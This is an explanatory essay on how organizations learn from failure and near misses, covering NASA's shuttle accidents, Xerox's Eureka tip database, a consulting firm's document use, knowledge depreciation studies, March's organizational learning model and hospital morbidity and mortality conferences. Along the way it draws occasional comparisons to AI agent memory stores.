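NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the ramp area. It counted only flights since the last loss that it knew of, and it gave the right ramp the same risk as the left, although no one had ever seen foam come off the right one. The Board found seven losses from the left ramp, including the one on *Columbia*'s last flight, among the 72 flights with good enough images. That is a rate of about 10%, ten times the 1% risk implied by the safety office's estimate.

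NASA had also received a much clearer warning. In December 1988, debris from a booster struck the shuttle *Atlantis*, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie beneath the missing tile, and the commander later told the Board that without it the heat might have burned through. NASA treated the problem as solved because it was switching to a better material on the booster. The switch addressed one source of debris, but not the danger of debris from elsewhere hitting a vulnerable spot.

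In 1988, NASA asked the crew to inspect the shuttle during the flight. In 2003, engineers asked for images of *Columbia* in orbit, and managers told them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. But only the pictures could have shown how serious the damage was. As with the O-rings, an earlier decision that the problem was minor made it harder to get evidence against that decision.

### Did managers know they were gambling?

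Richard Feynman, a physicist on the *Challenger* commission, compared launching shuttles with known problems to playing Russian roulette. His comparison suggests the main criticism of Vaughan's account, which is that describing the process as gradual and cultural may excuse managers who gamble with other people's lives by continuing to fly with a known fault.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison to Russian roulette works only in hindsight. A player knows that the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's managers mostly believed that they faced a maintenance problem. Each launch seemed reasonable to them on its own. The Board also insisted that individuals remain responsible for their decisions, although replacing them would not fix the organization.

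The reply is more convincing for foam than for O-rings. Booster engineers had left records of their growing concern before *Challenger*, but the Board found no similar records of engineers' concern about foam. By the night before the *Challenger* launch, managers had heard a direct warning from the people who knew the joint best. They may have believed the joint was safe, but they must have known that others disagreed.

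Schedule pressure also contributed to both accidents. In late 2002, delaying the next shuttle flight beyond early December would have threatened the launch date for a major part of the International Space Station. Pressure and normalization could easily reinforce each other, because managers see no reason for an expensive delay over a problem they regard as routine, and the expense gives them a reason to keep regarding it as routine.

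The Board's comparison is also limited because it starts with two accidents and works backward. NASA accepted many other faults, most of which probably never hurt anyone. It also stopped launches, sometimes for months, over problems it considered serious, such as faulty wiring. To learn how dangerous it is to accept a fault after several safe flights, researchers would also need to count the cases where nothing went wrong.

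### How much a safe flight proves

NASA could point to 24 flights without a loss before *Challenger* and 87 between the two accidents. If every flight has the same, independent chance p of ending in disaster, then the chance of n safe flights in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

*Columbia*'s last mission was the shuttle program's 113th, so NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1.8%. At that rate, a run of 24 safe flights would happen about 65% of the time, and a run of 87 about 21% of the time. Both runs could therefore have happened at a level of risk that few people would accept in an airliner.

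A flight that returns with unexpected damage shows one way the next flight could fail. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that people tend to overlook this. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. In their view, people judge such events as successes and then feel safer, even if the calculated risk has not fallen.

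In experiments, people rated a lucky escape much like an ordinary success, and knowing about near misses led them to take more risk. One experiment isolated the effect of near misses by giving two groups the same failure data but having only one group read about earlier near misses.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later studied near misses with hazards such as hurricanes. They concluded that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

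These experiments support the Board's reply to Feynman because they show that people can take a larger risk while sincerely feeling safer. They are less informative about why groups of engineers made the same mistake when they had years to study the evidence.

ReasoningBank's judge, which returns only "success" or "failure", would probably also label many near misses successes. An agent could then write a confident lesson from a run that succeeded by luck. Stored successes can also make agents less likely to refuse harmful requests.

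### What launch organizations learn from failure

If people file near misses as successes, it matters how much organizations learn from success. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit, using a statistical model to estimate how an organization's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed.

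Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not, and they learned more from failures than from successes. Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly the benefit of experience faded. In a simple model of this kind, the stock of useful knowledge in year t is

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where eₜ is what the organization learns that year and λ is the share of earlier knowledge that it keeps. They estimated this share at 89% a year for knowledge from failures and 34% for knowledge from successes. If those rates stayed constant, an organization would still have about 70% of what it learned from a failure after three years, but only 4% of what it learned from a success.

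The researchers inferred these percentages from how well past launches predicted later ones, not by measuring what employees remember. Other changes after a failure, such as a larger budget or a long pause for repairs, could also make the next launch safer. Organizations that gave up after failing had no later launches to count.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* notes that studies of historical records usually find that organizations learn from failure, while fieldwork inside organizations makes such learning seem surprising. The setting may explain part of the difference. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out that launch failures are prominent and hard to hide. Staff in an ordinary office, by contrast, can often keep a failure quiet.

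The outcome of a shuttle mission affected how thoroughly foam loss was investigated. Foam came off during the launch of *Atlantis* in October 2002, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. After the *Columbia* accident in 2003, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The earlier foam loss could have prompted some of the same questions before the *Columbia* crew died.

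Even lessons from a disaster can fade. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had made many of the changes recommended after *Challenger*, but that later management decisions had undone them. If NASA had lost knowledge at the average rate Madsen and Desai found for knowledge gained from failures, about 14% would have remained after the 17 years between the accidents. This is only an illustration, because the average may not apply to a single agency or to so large a failure.

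A study co-authored by Madsen and described by Georgetown University found that airlines learned from near misses when these belonged to a recognized category and that category had already caused accidents. Before 2003, foam strikes met only the first condition. NASA had a name for them and a long record of them, but they had never destroyed a shuttle.

After *Columbia*, a NASA review team adopted the principle that "anomalies should be considered problems until proven otherwise." This puts the burden of proof back on those who want to launch. It could also require a lot of work, since every shuttle mission had many anomalies. Engineers could not investigate all of them equally thoroughly, so NASA would still have to decide which to investigate first, and its past judgments of what was minor would be a poor guide.

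## Corporate knowledge stores

NASA struggled to get managers to read its lessons. Xerox did better with a database of repair tips, which its technicians wrote and used themselves. But at one consulting firm, sales teams that consulted more stored documents were less likely to win contracts. Researchers have also measured how fast a company's experience loses its value. The organization theorist James March built a model in which a shared body of beliefs stops improving once everybody agrees with it.

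### Xerox's Eureka

By the mid-1980s, Xerox copiers had become so complex that individual machines had their own quirks and new kinds of failure kept appearing. Julian Orr, an anthropologist quoted by Works in Progress, observed that "rote procedure cannot address unknown problems." The technicians he studied kept up with the machines mainly by telling one another stories about difficult repairs.

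A story helps only the people who hear it. In the 1990s Xerox developed Eureka, a system that let technicians share fixes with colleagues elsewhere. A technician who solved a problem that the official documents did not cover wrote up the fix as a short tip. Experienced colleagues who knew that type of machine reviewed the tip and could reject or improve it. Xerox released it only after they approved it, with the author's name attached.

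The byline gave technicians a reason to contribute and to be careful, since colleagues would know who had written a bad tip. Writing a tip was probably less risky than writing a lesson at NASA, because technicians described problems they had solved rather than mistakes they had made.

Eureka therefore had a check between writing an item and filing it, the step Ding and colleagues call the missing gate in agent memory. It also benefited from the fast feedback in copier repair. A technician who follows a bad tip usually finds out the same day, because the copier still doesn't work, whereas spacecraft designers may wait years to learn whether a lesson was any good.

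The best-known estimate is that Eureka saved Xerox about $100 million. John Seely Brown, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Paul Duguid published that figure in 2000. It came from people close to the project, and any such estimate depends on guessing what the same repairs would have cost without the tips.

Xerox's commercial interest is another reason for caution about the story. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Cox compares Orr's study of the technicians with a later management case study. Orr describes the technicians' knowledge as spoken, improvised and shared, while the later study treats it as something a company can put in a database and count. Cox links the change to Xerox's need to rebrand itself and sell a product. This doesn't make the savings false, but Xerox stood to gain from a story that gave the database most of the credit.

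Technicians' daily habits suggest that shared tips account for only some of the time saved on repairs. Yamauchi (2003) observed that technicians sometimes followed the company's official repair procedures step by step, but more often pieced together their own answer from many sources, including other technicians and informal tips. When a repair draws on a tip, a phone call and ten years of practice, it is hard to tell how much of the time saved is due to the tip.

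Eureka's success also produced overlapping tips, because so many technicians wrote about the same machines. Technicians complained that the duplicates got in their way, and researchers started a project to sort them out. The US Navy had kept its own database free of duplicates by leaving out any lesson similar to an existing one, but it then lost the evidence that a problem kept recurring. Merging the tips while counting how many technicians had reported each fault would avoid both problems.

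### When stored documents lose the contract

*When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance* (Haas and Hansen, 2005) studied a consulting firm, given the pseudonym Centra, with more than 10,000 consultants in the United States. The firm had spent heavily on a searchable database of industry analyses, slides from earlier projects, standard prices and best practices. It also encouraged consultants to call colleagues for advice. Haas and Hansen wanted to know whether the database or the advice helped teams write proposals for new clients, which usually took one to three months.

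They drew a random sample of 259 recent bids and sent a survey to the leader of each team. After they dropped bids with no reply or no known outcome, 182 remained. Centra won 67 of the 80 contracts for which it was the sole bidder, but only 45 of the 102 for which it had competitors. The main analysis covers the competitive bids.

Each leader rated on a seven-point scale how much the team had consulted documents from the database. Leaders also reported how many colleagues from outside the team had helped and for how long. This help averaged 119 hours per competitive bid. Haas and Hansen then estimated how the two kinds of help affected the odds of winning, adjusting for factors such as the leader's sales experience, team size, the time available and whether the client already worked with Centra or a competitor.

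They had expected documents to help, and found the opposite. In their simplest model, the coefficient for document use was −1.40. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 1.35 points on the scale, therefore multiplied the odds of winning by

e^(−1.40) ≈ 0.25.

A team with an even chance would drop to about 20%. Advice from colleagues had no clear effect on average.

The effects varied widely around these averages, however. Documents did more harm when a team had experience with the kind of work on offer, and when it faced more rivals. Advice was also less useful to experienced teams, but more useful to teams that faced more rivals. The table shows the direction of each effect in the full model, for teams well below and well above average experience.

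| Team and bid | More documents | More advice from colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced team, one rival | Helps | Helps |
| Inexperienced team, six rivals | Hurts | Helps |
| Experienced team, six rivals | Hurts most | Helps slightly |
| Experienced team, one rival | Hurts | Hurts |

Haas and Hansen present the same four cases, but their value for low competition is slightly below zero rival bidders, which is impossible. The directions of the effects stay the same with one rival, the fewest in their data, but documents then help only teams with below-average experience.

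They offer two explanations. The first is that searching for documents, reading them and reworking them takes hours that a team could spend on the client's particular problem. An inexperienced team benefits from those hours because it has to learn the basics anyway, while an experienced team mostly reads what it already knows. The second is that rival firms have similar documents, so a proposal built from them is likely to resemble the competition's. A colleague who talks through the client's situation can help the team offer something different.

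March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* contains a small model of competition that helps explain why the number of rivals matters so much. If the quality of rivals' proposals varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a firm that relies on tried material might average slightly higher, at 0.2, with half the spread. Against one rival, it has the better proposal 57% of the time. Against nine, it has the best proposal only about 4% of the time, compared with 10% for a firm just like its rivals. Its proposals are seldom very bad, but the best of ten is usually exceptional. Documents may have narrowed the spread at Centra, but that is a guess, since Haas and Hansen recorded who won and not how good each proposal was.

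Experienced teams at Centra may have kept using material that hurt them because the firm expected them to use its database. Performance reviews covered how much each consultant used the firm's knowledge, and team leaders routinely asked whether people had checked the database. Haas and Hansen suspect that some teams were going through the motions, much as one NASA manager had with the lessons database.

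The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. The full model fits 18 explanatory variables to only 96 bids, and the coefficient for documents changes from −1.40 to −3.71 as variables are added. Nobody assigned teams to use more or fewer documents, so a team with a weak case may have searched harder because it expected to lose. The controls for skill and client ties reduce this concern but do not remove it.

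Most leaders also answered the survey after they knew the result, and a leader who had lost might have blamed the documents. Haas and Hansen compared their answers with those of 20 leaders whose bids were still open and found no significant difference in reported use. Twenty is a small group for such a test, but the survey reassuringly asked how much teams had used documents rather than how good the documents were.

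In a follow-up using data on 182 sales teams, Haas and Hansen (2007) found that electronic documents saved time but did not improve the quality of the work or make the team look more competent to the client. Advice from colleagues improved both the work and the client's impression of the team, but saved no time. A company that judged its database by hours saved would therefore consider it a success, even if its teams were losing contracts.

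ReasoningBank's agent also did worse when it retrieved lessons from more past tasks. The cause is probably different, since a search function finds the lessons almost instantly and the agent has no rivals to stand out from. Irrelevant lessons may distract it.

### How fast experience loses its value

A document stays in a database until somebody deletes it, but the experience of the people who wrote it can lose its value much sooner. Linda Argote and her colleagues measured this with a change to the learning curve for aircraft factories. The ordinary curve counts every unit ever built equally. Theirs lets older experience fade, as Madsen and Desai's model of rocket launches does, but month by month:

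Eₜ = λEₜ₋₁ + qₜ.

E is the stock of experience, q is the number of units built that month, and λ is again the share of the earlier stock that remains. Costs depend on E instead of total output. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve.

Suppose a shipyard finishes 10 ships a month and loses 20% of its experience each month, so λ is 0.8. Its stock of experience, measured in ships, is 10 after the first month, 0.8 × 10 + 10 = 18 after the second and 24.4 after the third. The stock levels off at 50, where the monthly loss of 10 cancels the gain from 10 new ships. Even a decade of building at this pace would not improve the yard beyond that level.

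If the yard then closes for six months, it keeps 0.8⁶, or 26%, of its stock, equivalent to about 13 ships. If costs follow the learning curve with an exponent of 0.32, as in the airframe example, the next ship will cost about 53% more than the last one before the closure. With a monthly loss of 5%, the stock would level off at 200 ships before the closure, the yard would keep 74% of it, and the next ship would cost about 10% more.

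Estimates of how fast organizations lose knowledge vary widely. Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. They concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month. Peter Thompson later adjusted for other factors and put the loss at 3% to 6% a month, according to the researcher César Hidalgo, quoted by kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. After an idle year, a yard would keep 3% to 14% of its knowledge on the earlier estimate and 48% to 69% on the later one.

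Such a large revision is a reason for caution about the method. Researchers infer a shipyard's knowledge from its productivity because they can't observe the knowledge directly. Anything else that lowers productivity can therefore look like forgetting unless they account for it.

Pizza stores are easier to study closely because they do nearly the same job every week. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) covers 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania over a year and a half. The stores all belonged to the same chain, but 10 franchisees owned them. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but that experience lost its value rapidly. Stores learned from others with the same owner but not from those with different owners.

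Not every organization loses knowledge quickly. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* reports virtually no depreciation across seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. The firm also learned faster as it gained experience. The drawings and calculations that engineers produce as part of the job may preserve more of what they learn than a pizza kitchen's work does, but evidence from one firm isn't enough to establish the reason.

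A company can lose experience because its employees forget or because they leave. Researchers found no clear evidence that staff turnover caused the losses in the shipyards or the pizza stores. But their data described whole organizations, so they had to treat the experience of departed and current employees as equal.

In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) followed individual paramedics through records of every ambulance run for injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is close and free, so a company can't save the hard cases for its best crews. David and Brachet could therefore compare λ, the share of past experience that paramedics who stay retain, with γ, the share that the company retains when someone leaves.

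If the company kept 90% of the stayers' experience and 70% of the leavers', then fading skill would account for a loss of 10 points and departure for another 20. These figures are only illustrative, but they match David and Brachet's finding that turnover did about twice as much damage as the decay of individual skill.

They argue that poor records make both problems worse. People who stay have nothing to refresh their memory, and newcomers can't read what their predecessors knew. An agent's stored notes largely avoid both problems, although they can go out of date when a tool or website changes.

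### March's organizational code

In all of these cases, lessons pass from people to a store and back again. March's 1991 model describes how an organization's knowledge changes when both transfers happen at once, with members learning from a shared set of beliefs while the organization revises those beliefs based on what its members believe.

The model has a hidden reality, 50 members and an organizational code, meaning the organization's official beliefs as expressed in its rules, procedures and training. Reality consists of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. A member's belief about each fact is 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. At the start, each of the three is equally likely, so the average member knows nothing, and the code is 0 throughout. Each period, two things happen at the same time:

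1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code holds an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability p₁. March calls this socialization.
2. The code learns from its better-informed members, those whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code does. On each fact where the majority of this group disagrees with the code, the code may switch to the majority's view. If k more of them disagree with the code than agree with it, the chance of a switch is 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ.

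For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and three more members disagree with the code than agree with it, the chance of a switch is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

Members never check their beliefs against the facts or learn directly from each other. The facts affect learning only by determining which members count as better informed. The code can copy these members' false beliefs along with their true ones, and members can copy false beliefs from the code.

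Over time, the members' beliefs and the code converge until they all agree, and then nothing changes, whether the beliefs are true or false. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and measured how accurate the organization's beliefs were at that point. Beliefs were most accurate when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from the members. Organizations whose members conformed quickly reached agreement sooner, but with less accurate beliefs.

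The code, or official view, can improve only by drawing on members who disagree with it. Members who adopt it usually gain, because it is generally closer to reality than the average member's beliefs. But they may also give up correct beliefs that the code does not yet include.

### A worked example

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, cut the model down to a single fact, which makes the cost of conformity easy to calculate. Suppose a repair manual gives the wrong cause for a fault, and only one technician knows the right one. Each month there is a probability p that she gives in and accepts the manual's version, and a probability q that the editors take up hers. Both respond to what the other believed at the start of the month, which leaves three possibilities:

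- With probability q, the editors correct the manual, and everyone eventually learns the right cause.
- With probability p(1 − q), she gives in and the editors miss her correction. Now nobody knows the right cause, and nobody can bring it back.
- With probability (1 − p)(1 − q), nothing changes, and they try again next month.

The chance that the right answer wins in the end is therefore

q / (q + p(1 − q)).

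Let q be 0.3. If the technician is stubborn, with p at 0.1, the right answer wins with probability 0.3/0.37, or 81%. If she conforms quickly, with p at 0.9, the probability is 0.3/0.93, or 32%. The editors are equally attentive in both cases, but a stubborn technician gives them more months to notice her.

If the manual had been right from the beginning, quick conformity would only have spread the right answer sooner. This makes the danger hard to see from inside the organization, where quick learners look like good employees as long as the manual is right.

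March also found that a mixture of fast and slow learners ends up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average speed. Suppose two technicians know the right cause. If each has a 50% chance of giving in during a given month, the chance that both do is 25%. If their chances are 90% and 10%, it is only 9%. With q still at 0.3, the right answer's chance of winning under Jo's formula is 56% in the uniform pair and 81% in the mixed one.

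But until everyone agrees, fast learners know more than slow ones, partly because the code they learn from has itself learned from the slow learners. March points out that no member has an obvious personal reason to learn slowly while others learn fast, so an organization that leaves the choice to individuals will probably end up with too few dissenters.

### New recruits and a changing world

Hiring is another way to maintain disagreement. In a version of the model where some members leave each period and recruits with random beliefs replace them, the recruits know less on average than the people who left. Yet when members conform quickly, moderate turnover improves the code, because the code already contains most of what long-serving members know, and a recruit is occasionally right about something the code has wrong. When members conform slowly, the organization already has enough variety,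 and turnover only makes the code worse. The benefit also shrinks if the organization hires people whose beliefs already match the code.

Turnover matters most when reality changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the organization's code became more accurate for a while, then stopped adapting as members came to agree, and ended up no more accurate than chance. With 10% of members leaving each period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

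In the pizza stores, experience lost its value over time, whereas the organization in March's model forgets nothing and confidently keeps believing things that used to be true. The competency trap also keeps an organization on an old path, but it does so through growing skill at a familiar method. In March's model, the alternatives disappear because nobody believes in them any longer.

Agents that all read one memory store are in some ways like an organization with a very high p₁. Each agent gets the official view at the start of its next task, whereas people can take months to accept it. The comparison is loose because agents sometimes ignore their notes, and copies of one model may have had little variety of opinion to lose.

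The model generously assumes that the code can identify exactly which members have more knowledge than it contains. A real company has to infer this from results, and someone with good results may have been lucky. ReasoningBank's judge must similarly decide which runs succeeded, and it also makes mistakes.

### What later work changed

Jo's exact solutions confirm most of March's simulation results, including the value of slow conformity and of a mixture of learners. They also give a more precise estimate of the best turnover rate. With a single member and both learning probabilities at 0.5, it is about 14% per period when the fact has a 2% chance of being redrawn at random, and about 26% when that chance is 10%. Even at the best rate, knowledge tends to decline as the world becomes less stable.

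Jo's simplified model does not reproduce one of March's findings. In Jo's version of a stable organization, faster learning by the code is always better. March found this only when members conform slowly. When they conform quickly, a code that learns more slowly ends up with more knowledge. The difference probably arises because Jo's code copies only correct beliefs, since a member who is better informed about a single fact must be right about it. In March's version, someone who is right about 20 facts may be wrong about the other 10, and a code that learns quickly can copy those errors before the members correct them.

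Other researchers changed who learns from whom. Jo lists versions in which members forget beliefs or talk to each other directly. In one of these, Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling split the organization into partly isolated groups. They found in 2010 that a moderate number of links between the groups worked best, because good ideas could spread, but not so fast that every group soon believed the same things.

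Researchers also disagreed about how to check the original model. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended it using the program March had written and shared. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt it from the published description. Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, argues that rebuilding is the better test, because people who read the original program first tend to accept its hidden assumptions as details. This resembles March's own argument, since a researcher who starts from the existing answer is less likely to arrive at a different one. Chanda accepts that shared code can help locate an error once a rebuilt model gives different results.

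The rebuilt model varied how much the members collectively know at the start, which March had held fixed. Chanda reports that lowering this knowledge reversed one of the model's important results. March's recommendation of slow conformity therefore depends on having members worth learning from, since a technician who refuses to accept the manual helps its editors only if she is sometimes right where it is wrong.

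## Hospital morbidity and mortality conferences

At morbidity and mortality conferences, clinicians regularly review deaths and complications in their own department. Most participants value these meetings, and many of the meetings lead to changes in how the department works. Few studies have measured whether patients then do better, and those that did had weak designs. Anesthesiologists also keep another kind of memory, a collection of malpractice claims from many hospitals, and often credit it with making surgery safer.

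### From Codman's cards to a training requirement

Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in the early 1900s, wanted hospitals to follow every patient long enough to find out whether the treatment had worked, and to learn from the failures. The American College of Surgeons' *Ernest A. Codman, MD, FACS, 1869-1940* calls this his End Result Idea. He wanted doctors to fill out a 5-by-8-inch card for each surgical patient, with the diagnosis and an account of the operation (the medical magazine Proto, 2015). The hospital promoted surgeons by seniority, which he considered "obviously incompatible with the End Result Idea" (quoted in *The End Results of Health Care*). He resigned and ran his own small hospital.

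Russell (2025), in *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, reports that Codman's 12-bed hospital treated 337 patients in a little over five years. In 1918 Codman published their results, including 123 adverse outcomes. He sorted the causes into lack of skill or knowledge, poor judgment, lack of care or equipment, and faulty diagnosis. He also allowed for incurable diseases, patients who refused treatment, and accidents outside the surgeon's control.

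His colleagues did not follow his example. At a public meeting in January 1915, he unveiled a cartoon of Boston's doctors getting rich from patients who never asked about results. The audience booed, and the local medical society asked him to step down as head of its surgical section.

Russell credits the Anesthesia Mortality Committee, which the Philadelphia County Medical Society set up in 1935, with inventing the conference. Russell argues that Codman did not invent it, because a conference is a discussion among peers, and Codman judged his own cases and addressed the public. Anesthesiologists volunteered their own cases to the committee, mostly deaths soon after surgery. Some people apparently feared that the audience would think badly of the doctors involved. By 1983 the body that accredits US residency programs had included the conference in its standards for all programs.

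The Philadelphia format gave doctors a more sympathetic audience, but it gave up Codman's practice of following every patient. That practice let him report 123 adverse outcomes among 337 patients and compare that rate with another surgeon's. A committee that hears only the cases people volunteer can't calculate a rate, so it can't tell whether its department is getting safer.

### How a case becomes an action

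In a morbidity and mortality conference, someone chooses a case, a doctor presents it, the group judges what went wrong, and someone may then make changes in response. Each step can distort the lesson.

In the traditional conference, a designated physician picked the cases without set criteria, according to *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds* (Churchill, Murphy and Smith, 2020). Selection still varies, with some departments choosing cases for their teaching value and others for their complexity or because the harm looks preventable. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Xiong, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 38 studies and found significant evidence that conferences underreport complications compared with registries that track them systematically. Proposed reasons include vague definitions of a complication and too little time to present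 every complication.

Clinicians at these conferences also say very little about care that went well or nearly went wrong. François, Prate and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, recorded 766 case presentations at French hospitals, of which 352 concerned deaths, 405 complications and nine near misses. If surgeons skip a certain scan for 200 patients and two do badly, the clinicians discuss those two, and skipping the scan looks reckless. Nobody mentions the other 198, or the patients whom an unnecessary scan would have harmed or delayed.

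The surgery department at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands tried to correct this. In its weekly meetings, staff review every patient discharged in the past week, including those who did well, and look ahead to every case planned for the next week. De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, who work at the center, think this gives staff a better sense of how often things go wrong (*The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, 2023). Like the US Army's opposing force, the department has a record of what it expected before it learns what happened. But its staff have less time for each case.

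Rank affects what people say when they present and discuss a case. The presenter is often a resident, a doctor still in training, whose career depends on the senior doctors in the audience. De Vos and colleagues add that a strong team spirit can help people support one another but also lead them to hold back criticism. Other staff who witnessed the case are often absent. In the median French conference, 80% of senior physicians attended at least one meeting during the year, but only 8% of nurses did. If a nurse noticed the first sign of trouble, the group may have to rely on a doctor's account of it.

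The group judging a case already knows that it ended badly, so both outcome bias and hindsight bias can affect the verdict. Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, describe a hospital that adopted a more structured format for discussing surgical cases. The share of complications that most participants considered avoidable then rose from 23% to 54%. The reviewers interpret this as better recognition of avoidable harm. But walking an audience that knows the outcome through each earlier decision could also make unavoidable complications seem avoidable. The study had no independent measure of which complications were avoidable.

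De Vos and colleagues recommend discussing the process of care instead of debating in hindsight whether the harm was preventable. They also warn against conclusions such as "be more careful next time," which leave the conditions of the work unchanged. Groups that look for individual mistakes usually find them. Participants at one children's surgery department attributed nearly all errors to individuals before the department restructured its conference, and still attributed 79% of failures to individuals afterward.

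Blame also affects which cases reach the meeting, since doctors who expect humiliation have a reason to keep quiet. The sociologist Charles Bosk, whose study of surgical training Russell summarizes, described surgeons publicly confessing their errors and asking their colleagues' forgiveness. Those who refused risked exclusion from the group. The ritual can teach responsibility, but a surgeon may satisfy it by sincerely apologizing for an error that a badly arranged operating room made likely, without anyone changing the room.

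Finally, even after a thorough discussion, somebody has to be responsible for acting on the lesson. Only half of the US internal medicine residency programs surveyed had a process for following up on errors identified at their conferences, according to *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum*.

### How openly doctors discussed errors

For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues sent trained physician observers to conferences at four US teaching hospitals between July 2000 and April 2001. For each of 332 case presentations, the observers noted whether medical care had harmed the patient (an adverse event), whether an error had caused the harm, and whether the group called it an error.

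| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases presented | 100 | 232 |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused an adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that the group discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Errors that the group attributed to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |
| Average time per case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time spent on audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |

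Internal medicine conferences spent three times as long on each case as surgery conferences, but invited speakers took up 43% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives roughly five minutes of audience discussion per case in internal medicine and four in surgery, so internal medicine participants had little extra time to work out what had gone wrong.

A regular attendee would hear errors discussed about seven times a year at internal medicine conferences and 44 times at surgery conferences, according to UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003). The researchers suspected that accreditation rules explained much of the difference, because surgical programs had to discuss all deaths and complications every week and internal medicine programs had no similar requirement. If so, requiring staff to present certain cases may do more to get errors discussed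 openly than urging them to be honest.

Internists also seemed more willing than surgeons to discuss other people's mistakes. Four of the ten cases with errors discussed in internal medicine conferences involved errors by other specialists, such as radiologists or surgeons, compared with nine of 80 in surgery conferences. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the idea that people find errors easier to discuss when the person responsible is not in the room.

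Surgeons were not fully open either. In both specialties, the doctors leading the discussion rarely said explicitly that they were discussing an error, and rarely acknowledged making one themselves. Residents learn from their seniors how much a doctor can safely admit. In the US Army's opposing force, by contrast, senior leaders admitted their mistakes first.

The observers had to decide for themselves what counted as an error, and they too knew how each case had ended. They watched only four hospitals, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, when American medicine was just beginning to respond to a prominent report on medical errors. Robert Wachter, who chaired UCSF's patient safety committee, said when the study came out that many of the proposed changes had already happened. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of what happens in conferences today. The comparison between specialties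 holds up better because it suggests how much a meeting's format affects what people say in it.

### What participants think

French health authorities made the conferences mandatory in high-risk specialties in 2010. *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences* (Lecoanet, Vidal-Trecan and colleagues, 2016) surveyed attendees of 54 conferences at teaching hospitals in Grenoble, Nice and Paris. Of 1,134 professionals, 698 replied.

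About 90% agreed at least partly that their conference was well run, and 86% that it avoided blame. The figures are lower for total agreement, with 63% totally agreeing that the conference improved patient safety and only 36% that it avoided blame. Residents were less convinced of the safety benefit than senior physicians (53% against 68%). Lecoanet and colleagues point out that residents change units every six months, so they may leave before any improvement appears.

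Examining failures seems to have made the meetings less comfortable. In conferences that did not examine failures, 49% of participants totally agreed that the meeting avoided blame, compared with 34% in conferences that examined failures without thoroughly analyzing their causes. Lecoanet and colleagues argue that thorough analysis removes this problem by shifting attention from people to the system. Their figures give that argument little support, because the share was about the same whether or not a conference analyzed failures thoroughly (35% and 37%).

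In conferences that analyzed failures thoroughly, 72% of participants totally agreed that the meeting improved safety, compared with 61% in other conferences. A department may therefore have to choose, at least at first, between a meeting that everyone finds comfortable and one that they find useful.

Participants' opinions also depended somewhat on how much the conferences changed. In departments that planned, carried out and checked more changes, 69% of participants totally agreed that the conference improved safety, compared with 60% in less active departments. People were therefore nearly as likely to hold this view when the conference changed little.

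Satisfied participants may be right that the conferences work, but few are in a position to know. A surgeon can tell whether a discussion was useful, but would need infection rates from before and after, and some way to rule out other causes, to know whether it reduced infections. People who dislike the conferences may also have been less likely to attend or answer the survey.

### What the conferences changed

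François and colleagues followed 59 conferences at the same three hospitals for a year. They read the minutes and other documents, sat in on a meeting of each conference, and listed every improvement the group decided on. At the end of the year, they asked the leaders what had happened with these decisions and checked the answers against documents.

They found 282 decisions to act. Seventeen of the 59 conferences produced none. The other 42 varied widely. Departments carried out most of these decisions at least partly, but evaluated few of them:

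| Stage | Number of the 282 actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had a person in charge | 150 | 53% |
| Had a timeline | 97 | 34% |
| Carried out at least partly | 215 | 76% |
| Carried out fully | 187 | 66% |
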